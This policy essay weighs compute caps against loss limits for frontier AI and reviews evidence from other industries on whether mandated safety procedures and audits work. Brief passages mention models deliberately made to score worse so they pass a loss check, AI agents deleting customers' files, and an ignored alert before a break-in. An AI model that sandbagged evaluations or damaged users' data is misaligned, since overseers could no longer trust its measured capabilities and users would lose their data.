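In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a fairly mundane explanation for the acceleration: OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of spare computing power. If so, part of the acceleration is catch-up and may not last, and a cap would have stopped the part that came from larger training runs. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

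There are too few months of data to assume that efficiency is now improving seven times as fast. But anyone who sets a cap assuming threefold yearly gains should plan for the possibility that they might have to lower it much sooner.

### Limiting the loss instead

A limit on pretraining loss would deal with efficiency directly, because a model whose loss was too low would break the limit however little computing its developer had used. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), describes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a promise by each developer not to go below a given loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

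The main problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Lorica adds that Anthropic expects developers under such a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

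Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He compared 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. A limit on loss would therefore slow progress by about half at most, with a plausible range from a quarter to two-thirds. This may not hold for the leading companies' models, and developers would probably work harder on the later stages of training if the first were limited.

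The MIRI cap counts reinforcement learning as training, so it covers the gap that a limit on loss leaves open. It doesn't count the computing a model uses to work through an answer after training, which can also get more out of the same model. The two limits together would be harder to get around than either alone, but they would also give inspectors more to do. To check a loss, inspectors would have to run the developer's unreleased model on text it had never seen and make sure nobody had made it predict badly on purpose, which would put them back in the laboratory reading code. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

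### What the Partial Test Ban shows about crowding out

Even if inspectors have time for both jobs, a weak agreement might use up the political will for a strong one. Advocates of limits can point to the 1963 test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but they could not agree on inspections for underground tests and continued them. Governments did not adopt the text of a complete ban until 1996.

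On one reading, the partial nuclear test ban delayed a complete one. It ended the superpowers' most visible tests and the fallout they spread, so the public had less reason to press for a complete ban. The two governments had also narrowed their disagreement over inspections to four a year, and they might have kept negotiating if they had not had an easier treaty to sign.

The opposite reading is that a complete ban was unattainable. The dispute over inspections reflected a real fear of spying, and the arms race gave both sides reasons to keep testing. If that is right, refusing the partial treaty would have prolonged testing in the air and probably would not have ended underground testing any sooner. The history fits either reading, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. The CORRTEX dispute of the 1980s provides better evidence of deliberate delay.

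The 1963 treaty is an awkward example for people who prefer limits to procedures, because it was itself a limit. It banned tests that other countries could detect from a distance and had no rules about how to conduct a test safely. The two governments then moved their testing underground, the one place the treaty did not cover. AI developers under a cap on training could similarly shift their effort to data, reinforcement learning or longer thinking time, depending on what the cap left out. The treaty is therefore a warning about any agreement that covers only what is easy to check, including one that only counts chips.

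### What governments were willing to discuss in 2026

Procedures may be all that states will accept for now. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side in talks with China planned for September 2026, rejected a halt: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." According to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the American government had instead suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks.

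China's state broadcaster set out two conditions. The countries should first separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States should show that its rules bind its own companies, for instance through outside audits. The broadcaster also raised joint testing, and possible regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Audits and tests are procedures, but regulation could include a capability limit.

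The Center for American Progress, a think tank that wants the two countries to slow AI development together, did not propose a cap for these talks either. It asked for an emergency hotline, an agreed definition of a serious threat, a working group on pacing, open publication of alignment research and a joint statement by the two presidents. It evidently thought governments would have to agree on what they feared before they could agree on a cap.

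China already requires developers to register and test their models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States and China would both gain from sharing tests and safeguards, since either might produce the next advance. An agreement on testing could build on what Chinese officials already do, whereas a cap on capabilities would require both countries to stop something they are spending heavily on.

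American rules also mostly concern procedures. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, will require independent audits from January 2028. The White House accord consists of controls and audits, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The administration is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but that would give the procedures legal force without adding a capability limit.

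The clearest exception is the American government's treatment of individual models. It restricted the release of GPT-5.6 and used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks. These were limits on capability of a sort, but they applied to the release of existing models, not to training. Chinese models with published weights were exempt. These actions suggest that a government hostile to regulation will still restrict a model when a particular ability alarms officials.

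The invented example from the beginning of this section shows how much political feasibility matters. Suppose negotiators have time to pursue only one agreement, and states are 90 per cent likely to accept one on procedures. Its expected value is 0.9 × 6, or 5.4 percentage points of protection. A limit is worth 15 points if states accept it, so it is the better goal only if they are more than 36 per cent likely to do so. Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not yet exist. But if the procedure had a 5 per cent chance of working instead of 20, the limit would need only a 9 per cent chance of acceptance. Someone who thinks today's safety procedures are nearly worthless can therefore reasonably push for a limit that states will probably reject.

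Delay also makes capability limits harder to enforce. The MIRI agreement lets people keep using existing models, which was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require far more intrusive inspections.

### When to lift a limit

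Limits and procedures compete less for capacity than the opportunity-cost argument implies, partly because inspectors can use the same access to check both. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine company data. Governments could use such inspectors to enforce a range of policies, including a slowdown. Scher and colleagues would also reach their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

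A limit also has to end at some point, or at least come with conditions for ending it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting theirs when alignment researchers have a several-year record of solving problems, experts agree that their methods work, and states have strong controls against misuse. Under the limit on loss that Kaplan describes, developers could similarly cross each threshold only after their monitoring reached a milestone. In both schemes, somebody eventually has to decide whether safety procedures work. The limit postpones validation and gives researchers more time for it, but they still have to do it.

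That is a serious objection to spending all inspection capacity on counting chips. Ten years into a halt, governments might know where every chip was without knowing whether it was safe to switch them back on. If political support for the cap faded before the evidence arrived, they would lift it without knowing. The permitted runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations offer a way to avoid this. Inspectors would already be reading the code, so they could also record which safety procedures each developer used and how its model later behaved. These models would be weaker than the ones people fear, so a procedure that worked on them might still fail on their successors. But governments would have little reason to lift the cap on the strength of a procedure that had failed even on the weaker models.

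## Do required safety procedures improve safety? Evidence from other industries

Even before a halt, AI regulators can learn from other industries what happens when firms must follow procedures of uncertain value. Governments and trade associations have imposed such procedures on factories, food processors and hospitals for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. A few of the procedures seem to have made people safer, while others had no detectable effect. It is very hard to tell whether such procedures prevent the rarest disasters.

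### Pollution plans in 14 American states

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that made factories review how they used toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those covered by the laws with those that were not. Toxic releases fell by more at the covered plants, which were also more likely to change their processes so that they created less waste.

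This is fairly direct evidence that requiring firms to plan can change outcomes, because the states required only planning and Bennear measured pollution. Managers who had never looked closely at their waste presumably found some cheap ways to reduce it.

The main weakness is that the plants reported their own releases. Under the federal rules of the time, a plant generally had to report on a listed chemical if it used more than 10,000 pounds of it in a year. A plant that used 10,500 pounds could cut its use by 5 per cent and stop reporting, and its releases would seem to fall to zero. Bennear therefore examined whether the laws also led plants to report on fewer chemicals. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution plans, closer monitoring can raise or lower the releases that plants report, depending on whether regulators can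 verify the figures. Another weakness is that states chose whether to pass these laws, and those concerned enough about pollution to do so may also have been reducing it in other ways.

The benefits may not last either. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, describes a concern raised by Bennear and others that planning becomes a paperwork exercise at some firms over time. Once managers have fixed the easy problems, they must still update the plan every year, but the updates may lead to few further improvements.

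### Plans for food and chemical safety

The American meat and poultry rules of 1996, described earlier, follow a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Salmonella became less common on most kinds of raw meat and poultry in the first years after the rules took effect. But the same rules set limits on salmonella, and government staff took samples to check whether plants met them. Plants might have improved because their managers planned better or because they knew the government would test their products.

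Both requirements began to apply to each plant at about the same time, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Reviewers found many incomplete plans in 2000–01, which is a reason to doubt that planning caused most of the improvement, although the plants they reviewed may have been worse than average.

Section 112(r) of the US Clean Air Act requires chemical plants to plan for accidents. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes this rule as an attempt to change how firms manage themselves. The rule is harder to evaluate than pollution laws, because a plant releases some pollution every year but may go decades without a serious accident.

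There is some evidence that the rule backfired at small firms. The Transportation Research Board describes a study in which some of them stored hazardous chemicals off-site, which kept the amount at the main site below the rule's threshold. Some of those chemicals ended up in unsafe conditions. An inspector who visited only the main site would have found nothing wrong. AI developers could do something similar if a rule applied only to models above a certain size or to models released to the public.

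### Why rare disasters leave so little evidence

The National Academies committee set out to compare ways of regulating dangerous industries such as pipelines and offshore drilling. It concluded that claims about the strengths and weaknesses of each approach are "too often anecdotal", and that systematic research on which approach works under which conditions is lacking. The committee included regulators, engineers and academics and took evidence from several countries, so it is unlikely to have overlooked a large body of good studies.

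Even many years without a disaster can be weak evidence that safety rules work. Many observers presumed that American rules for offshore drilling were working well until April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil. Only weeks earlier, President Obama had said that new technology had made drilling significantly safer. An industry with a 2 per cent chance of a disaster each year has a 67 per cent chance of going 20 years without one. A rule that halved the yearly risk would raise that chance only to 82 per cent.

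After the explosion, the US government required every offshore operator to set up a system for finding and managing its own risks, and to have outsiders audit it every three years. It is hard to tell what this achieved, because nobody records how much it improved on what companies would have done anyway. Many drilling companies also work in British waters, where the law had required similar systems for years, so the American rule may have changed little at those firms.

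Regulators have drawn opposite conclusions from their own experience about how detailed safety rules should be. The American pipeline regulator has been adding detail to its planning rules because some operators performed poorly under vague ones. British and Norwegian offshore regulators keep their rules general because they worry that detailed instructions would discourage companies from taking responsibility for safety. Both positions are reasonable, and there is little evidence to help choose between them.

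The committee suggests tracking near misses and other early signs of trouble. These happen often enough to count, but they may not be closely enough related to disasters for regulators to base legal limits on them. The committee also warns regulators against setting targets for things that are easy to measure but matter less.

### Surgical checklists

Deaths after surgery are common enough to study directly. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for operations. Staff using it confirm basic points aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm that they have the right patient and that no sponge is missing.

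*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared patients at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital introduced its checklist.

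| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the study, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | Fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be chance |
| Complications | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Measure of use | Staff carried out all six of the steps that researchers tracked for 57% of patients, up from 34% | Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

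If the checklist had cut deaths in Ontario by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, the death rate would have fallen to about 0.38 per cent. Urbach and colleagues had far more patients, so they would almost certainly have detected such a large effect, but a smaller one is still possible. If the fall they observed was real, it amounts to about 60 fewer deaths in the three months studied after the change.

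One explanation is that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without making the checks. Urbach and colleagues consider this possible, and mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39 per cent of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell by 77 per cent for those patients but did not fall for the others. That figure probably exaggerates the benefit, since a team may skip the checklist when a patient is already close to death. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014) reports that Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, also doubted Ontario's self-reported compliance figures.

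Recent video evidence shows that records can overstate compliance. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video recordings of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' records. The records listed 89 per cent of the checklist items as completed, but the videos showed that staff had completed only 47 per cent. On average, only 76 per cent of the people in the room stopped what they were doing to take part.

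These recordings come from a single operating room. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so they may have missed some silent checks. But the staff had agreed to be filmed, which would, if anything, have made them more careful. An auditor who read only the records would have reported a very good result.

The eight-hospital study by Haynes and colleagues may also have overstated the benefit, which would help explain the contrast with Ontario. It had no comparison group, so any other improvement at those hospitals during the study would have been credited to the checklist. The fall in the death rate at the four hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, could have been due to chance. One hospital carried out all six tracked steps for 94 per cent of its patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet its complication rate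 fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The checklist may have improved teamwork there, but staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were being studied.

The results from the Philippines are easier to explain. Complications at the Manila hospital fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent, mostly because far fewer wounds became infected. Over the same period, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent. The checklist succeeded there partly because it got staff to give antibiotics on time, which other researchers had already shown prevents infections. Few AI safety procedures could get staff to do something that has already been validated.

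Later research tends to suggest a real but smaller benefit. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, by Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, associates the checklist with a 36.6 per cent fall in deaths after surgery, but Scotland introduced it as part of a wider safety programme. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) examined three meta-analyses, all of which found roughly a quarter fewer deaths with the checklist. He rated confidence in them as "critically low" because of flaws in their methods, and most of the studies they pooled had not assigned patients or hospitals at random. He also thinks it is too late to run randomised trials of the checklist, because so many countries already use it.

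Both explanations for Ontario are probably partly right. The eight hospitals each had a local leader, a full-time data collector, visits from the researchers and information about their own weak points. Almost all the Ontario hospitals ran some training or education, but the province did not require team training, and the hospitals themselves reported the compliance figure it published. The Ontario study shows that a government can require a promising procedure, receive reports of nearly perfect compliance, and see little or no improvement in results, but it doesn't show that the checklist is useless.

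### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded by creating Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that became compulsory for its members. Each firm promised, among other things, to keep reducing its pollution, and its chief executive signed a yearly assessment of its progress. Until 2002 no outsider had to certify that the assessments were true, and the programme had no penalties for firms that made no progress.

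The economist Andrew King and the management scholar Michael Lenox published an early test of the programme in 2000, using pollution data from about 3,600 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. In one analysis, members reduced their pollution more slowly than other firms. In another, which allowed for lasting differences between firms, membership had no detectable effect. Both results were hard to interpret. The firms with the worst problems may have been the most likely to join, in which case members could compare badly with other firms even if the programme was helping them.

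Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons a company might join Responsible Care that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join, without directly affecting pollution at its plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant then became cleaner, the programme would be a likely cause.

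They found no such improvement on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants released 7 to 9 per cent more toxic air pollution than comparable plants, after adjusting for the number of employees and how poisonous each chemical was. Pollution across the industry was falling by about 6 per cent a year, so joining the programme would have offset roughly a year of progress. The increase is less certain than the lack of improvement, because it did not appear in every version. The method also assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't teach a company how to clean up its others more cheaply.

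It is not clear that the programme failed because nobody checked it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses the problems one would expect in such a programme: poor performers join to protect their reputations, members make less effort once they are in, and everyone relies on the efforts of others. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later studied accidents under the same programme, over the same years, and estimated that Responsible Care had reduced the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by about two-thirds, even though it had no outside certification at the time.

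A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. Firms may follow a voluntary procedure fairly well if it also protects them. AI developers have a strong interest in preventing their agents from deleting customers' files, but a weaker one in preventing harm to people who will never be their customers. Outside checks are probably more valuable for procedures that protect non-customers.

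### Random inspections of workplaces

The best-designed study of inspections comes from California, where the workplace safety agency chose some employers in hazardous industries at random to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with a plausible range of 2 to 18 per cent, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent.

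Because the agency chose whom to inspect at random, the result is unlikely to reflect a difference between careful and careless employers. However, it shows the effect of inspections, not of planning, because both groups were subject to the same safety rules, including California's requirement that employers have a written plan for preventing injuries. To test planning in the same way, a government would have to require plans from a random half of employers and exempt the rest.

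Many workplace rules also deal with dangers that people understand well, such as a saw without a guard. When an inspector makes an employer fit the guard, it is obvious why this prevents injuries. The California study, like the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, is good evidence that outside checks can change what firms do, but it gives much less support for checking compliance with procedures that may not work.

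### What separates the successes from the failures

| Procedure or check | Result | Who checked | Evidence that people really did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State pollution plans | Larger falls in reported releases | State governments | Plants reported more changes to their processes |
| Checklist in eight hospitals | Fewer deaths and complications | A trained data collector at each hospital | Records of six specific steps for each patient |
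| Checklist in Ontario | No significant change in either | The hospitals themselves | The hospitals' own totals |
| Responsible Care before 2002 | No cut in pollution, but fewer accidents | The members themselves | Self-assessments signed by chief executives |
| Random inspections in California | Fewer injuries | State inspectors | Inspectors visited the workplace |

Most of the successes had *outside checks*, while the failures in Ontario and on pollution lacked them. Responsible Care's record on accidents is the main exception. This pattern is suggestive at best, because the cases are few and differ in many other ways.

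A measurable outcome lets people find out whether a procedure works. Because hospitals already recorded deaths and complications for other purposes, Ontario could discover that its checklist had achieved little. If the province had collected only compliance reports, the checklist would have looked successful.

Whether staff actually adopt a procedure may matter most. Hospitals in the study where the checklist succeeded had much lower compliance figures than hospitals in Ontario, partly because the researchers used a stricter measure. A regulator who receives a figure close to 100 per cent should ask what counted as compliance.

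Outside audits of frontier AI developers are planned under the White House accord and Illinois law. For now, most of what the public knows about compliance comes from the companies themselves, as it did under Responsible Care.

AI has measurable outcomes for common failures, such as how often a filter stops a harmful request, but not for catastrophes. It also has no equivalent of Ontario's hospital records, which let researchers count deaths without relying on the staff who filled in the checklists. Developers found most of the known incidents involving AI agents through their own monitoring, and the public learns about such incidents only if the developer publishes them. Insurance claims and customer reports could provide a more independent record.

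Real adoption should be easier to verify in AI than in surgery. The Copenhagen researchers needed cameras to find out what staff had done, while a developer's computers can log every test. An auditor can also repeat a sample of the tests. Logs are less helpful when the procedure depends on human judgement. For example, OpenAI's staff reviewed the first warning before the Hugging Face break-in, so an auditor who only counted reviewed alerts would have marked it as handled.

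## Auditing internal controls under Sarbanes-Oxley and its effect on fraud

Corporate accounting offers a longer record of outsiders checking both a company's procedures and its results. After accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other American companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 covers *internal controls over financial reporting*, the routines meant to keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. For example, a company may require one employee to approve a payment and another to record it. Researchers still disagree about whether an auditor's report on these controls adds much to the company's own report, and whether a favourable report misleads investors.

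### Sections 404(a) and 404(b)

Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess its controls each year and publish their conclusion. They cannot call the controls effective if they find a *material weakness*, a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that a serious error in the accounts will go unnoticed. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls and publish an opinion on them, which is adverse if the auditor finds a material weakness.

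The auditor assesses whether the controls are well designed as well as whether staff carry them out, which goes somewhat beyond verifying compliance. The same auditor audits the company's accounts. Accounts can be accurate even when controls are weak, and good controls don't prevent every error, so a company can pass one audit and fail the other.

*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 98 companies that had lost an exemption from Section 404(b). Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, possibly because some companies paid for a practice audit. These figures only approximate the cost of attestation because auditors don't bill for it separately, and GAO's sample does not represent all companies.

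### Why exempt companies are a poor comparison group

Many companies need only the managers' assessment. Congress exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from the auditor's attestation. It also exempted "emerging growth companies", which are newly listed and have revenue below $1.235 billion, for at most five years. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, also exempted most companies with revenue below $100 million.

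Researchers can therefore compare companies with and without attestation. They often count *restatements*, which are corrections to a company's published accounts. GAO reproduces the SEC's figures for serious restatements of accounts from 2014 to 2016.

| Type of company | Auditor's attestation | Average share restating per year |
|---|---|---|
| Large (at least $700 million of publicly held shares) | Required | 1.5% |
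| Medium ($75 million to $700 million) | Required | 2.7% |
| Small (under $75 million) | Exempt | 2.5% |
| Emerging growth | Exempt | 4.0% |

Large companies, which have attestation, restated less than half as often as newly listed ones, which do not, but their additional accountants and experience could also explain the difference. Small and medium companies are more alike, and the medium ones restated slightly more often despite having attestation.

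The comparison can also be biased against attestation. A restatement happens only if somebody finds the error, so an auditor who looks harder may cause more restatements while making the accounts more accurate. Companies can also influence which group they are in. Cunningham (2025) notes in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, his testimony to a congressional subcommittee, that some may stay below the threshold by paying larger dividends or by borrowing instead of issuing shares.

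Unusual events can also distort the figures. Exempt companies made up 49 per cent of all companies but 77 per cent of restatements in 2021. Most of those restatements came from shell companies created to buy other businesses, many of which had to correct the same few accounting problems.

### Favourable opinions on unreliable accounts

*The effectiveness of the auditor's opinion on the internal controls* (Radu and Segalin Zanella, 2022) examines whether auditors warn of bad accounts by comparing 53 companies that restated their accounts with 53 that did not. All were large enough to need an auditor's attestation of their controls. Only 34 per cent of the restating companies had received an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66 per cent had received a favourable opinion, which their auditors revised after the problem became public,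 according to GAO.

This is a poor record. By revising their opinions, the auditors accepted that the controls had been ineffective, so they had misjudged the procedures as well as failed to warn about the accounts. The revisions also took little investigation, since under official guidance a restatement is a sign of a material weakness.

However, the 66 per cent figure does not mean that two-thirds of favourable opinions are wrong. Radu and Segalin Zanella chose a sample in which half the companies had restated, whereas only about 3 per cent of companies make serious restatements each year, according to *Data Points* (2025) from the PCAOB, the board Congress created to oversee auditors. Adverse opinions were also 28.3 percentage points less common among the companies with reliable accounts, which works out at 3 of those 53 companies. Applying these rates to 1,000 companies, 30 of which will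 restate, gives a rough idea of how reliable each type of opinion is.

| Auditor's opinion on controls | Accounts later restated | Accounts not restated | Share restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 10 | 55 | About 15% |
| Favourable | 20 | 915 | About 2% |

The chance of a restatement is about 15 per cent for companies with an adverse opinion and about 2 per cent for those with a favourable one, compared with 3 per cent for all companies. Investors therefore learn little from a favourable opinion, because most companies have reliable accounts anyway. An investor who assumed that auditors give adverse opinions to nine in ten companies with unreliable accounts would expect only 3 in every 1,000 companies to have unreliable accounts and a favourable opinion, but the actual number is 20.

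These estimates rest on only 53 restating companies, so the true share that received a warning could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 47 per cent. Radu and Segalin Zanella call auditors "somewhat effective" at raising red flags, which seems fair.

Cunningham cites figures from the Center for Audit Quality that support the same conclusion. From 2013 to 2022, only 8 to 26 per cent of the control reports that preceded a serious restatement mentioned an accounting issue that led to it. This test is stricter than Radu and Segalin Zanella's, because a report had to identify a cause of the restatement and not just any weakness.

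### Do weak controls predict fraud?

Most restatements correct honest mistakes, and only about 3 per cent involve fraud. There is good reason to doubt that internal controls prevent fraud by senior managers, who can order staff to ignore the controls or persuade colleagues to help evade them.

*Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015), a draft of a study published in 2017, tested whether auditors' reports of control weaknesses predicted frauds that had not yet come to light. It used auditors' opinions on internal controls from 2004 to 2007 and frauds revealed between 2005 and 2010. Fraud later came to light at 2.49 per cent of companies with reported weaknesses, compared with 0.92 per cent of matched companies without them.

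Auditors had reported a material weakness before 36 of the 127 frauds in the published study, or 28 per cent, and investors had no such warning of the rest. A warning was also far from proof of fraud, since more than 97 per cent of the matched companies that received one had no fraud come to light.

Ege argues in a press release from the American Accounting Association (2017) that investors and legislators should nonetheless heed these reports. According to the release, fraud was about 80 or 90 per cent more common at companies with reported weaknesses than at companies in general. Combined with the draft's figures, this implies that a favourable opinion lowered the chance of a fraud later coming to light only slightly, from about 1.6 to about 1.4 per cent.

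Company-wide weaknesses, such as a poor internal audit department, predicted fraud, but weaknesses in the handling of a particular account did not. Only five of the frauds occurred in an area where the auditor had reported a specific weakness. This suggests that controls over senior managers matter more than the detailed routines that take up much of a checklist.

A published weakness might also attract lawyers and investigators, who then find frauds they would otherwise have missed. To address this, Donelson and colleagues excluded cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the weakness, and the link remained. Their study shows that adverse opinions contain useful information, but it doesn't show that requiring attestation prevents fraud. To test whether it does, researchers need to compare similar companies with and without the requirement.

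### Evidence from the exemption thresholds

In the early years of Section 404, companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could delay complying. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and below this threshold, which were probably much alike otherwise. Iliev found that compliance made companies report their earnings more cautiously, which suggests that it restrained some exaggeration. Compliance was also costly, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. These results cover Section 404 as a whole, so they don't show how much the auditor's work added to the managers' own assessment.

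Jennifer McCallen and three other accounting researchers used the same threshold to study attestation from 2004 to 2015. They looked for a jump in results at the cutoff (a *regression discontinuity design*), focusing on companies with $25 million to $125 million of publicly held shares. Companies that complied with Section 404(b) paid about 50 per cent more in audit fees, but their accounts were no more reliable by the researchers' measures. The researchers summarised an early version of this work on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2019.

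Companies with attestation were slightly less likely to report weaknesses in their controls. McCallen and her co-authors took this as a sign that companies put more effort into their controls when they expected an outside audit. But weaknesses that managers reported without an auditor's attestation predicted restatements just as well. Guragi and Hutchinson, whom GAO cites, found in 2019 that reported weaknesses were more closely linked to restatements at companies with attestation, so it remains unclear whether attestation makes reported weaknesses a better predictor of restatements.

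The 2020 exemption for companies with low revenue provided another test. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, revised 2024) compared companies below the new revenue threshold with those just above it, before and after the change. It found no evidence that controls or accounts got worse at the exempted companies.

The exempted companies also rarely paid for an attestation voluntarily. McCallen and colleagues conclude that the companies did not think it worth the cost. Their choice is informative, but investors bear much of the harm from bad accounts, so a company might decline an audit that would be worthwhile for the company and its investors together. The rarity of voluntary attestations also suggests that few companies expect one to work as a costly signal of honesty.

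Neither study rules out a modest benefit. Researchers would need about 3,800 yearly observations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in restatements from 3 to 2 per cent, and the number of companies near a threshold is limited. The results also provide little evidence about the largest companies, which are more complicated and whose failures hurt more people.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, view the exemption less favourably. They estimate that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. Their sample included 5,302 such companies, and about 9.3 per cent of those that reported effective controls probably had ineffective ones, according to Freewritings (2018). Ge and colleagues estimate that the failure to fix these undisclosed problems reduced the companies' operating performance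 by $719 million, and that investors' unawareness of the problems delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

Adding those two figures would be wrong because the fall in market value would have happened anyway, and the delay mainly hurt people who bought shares while the price was too high. But the $719 million alone is almost twice the savings in fees.

That comparison leaves out what exempt companies saved in staff time. McCallen and her co-authors estimated that attestation raised selling and administrative costs by 25 per cent for companies near the threshold, although they could not detect this increase in 2009 and 2010. If the true figure is even a small fraction of that, internal savings could make the exemption worthwhile. However, *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* found no fall in investment at small companies that had to comply with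 Section 404.

The estimates of misreporting and the threshold studies may both be right. If attestation improves the accounts of only a few companies in every hundred, it could prevent real harm at those companies without detectably changing the average.

### Process over performance

In June 2025 Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told Congress that the Sarbanes-Oxley rules too often put "process over performance". He argued that companies design controls that are easy to audit instead of controls that work. He also said auditors spend scarce hours documenting and testing controls when they could be examining the difficult accounting judgements that often lead to restatements. He supported a bill to exempt more companies with low revenue.

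The threshold studies are consistent with his complaint, since they found higher costs without more reliable accounts. McCallen and her co-authors also cite research by Bhaskar, Schroeder and Shepardson that found less reliable reporting at companies with attestation. That would make sense if auditing the controls distracted auditors from the accounts.

Cunningham's evidence on restatements is weaker. He says their persistence suggests the act has not materially reduced errors. But his own figures show that restatements fell 73 per cent, from 1,788 in 2006 to 479 in 2024, while the number of public companies has fallen by less than half since the act. The fall doesn't prove that attestation worked, because Congress also strengthened audit committees and made senior executives certify the accounts. The 2006 peak may even have been a sign of success, if auditors were finding old mistakes.

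The accounting firms EY and Deloitte argue that attestation can reveal weaknesses that an audit of the accounts would miss. They earn fees from the work, but they are right, because a weak control may not have caused an error yet. Several members of company audit committees told GAO that attestation makes companies more disciplined. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) found that most of the studies it reviewed linked attestation to greater investor confidence, though some of that confidence may be misplaced.

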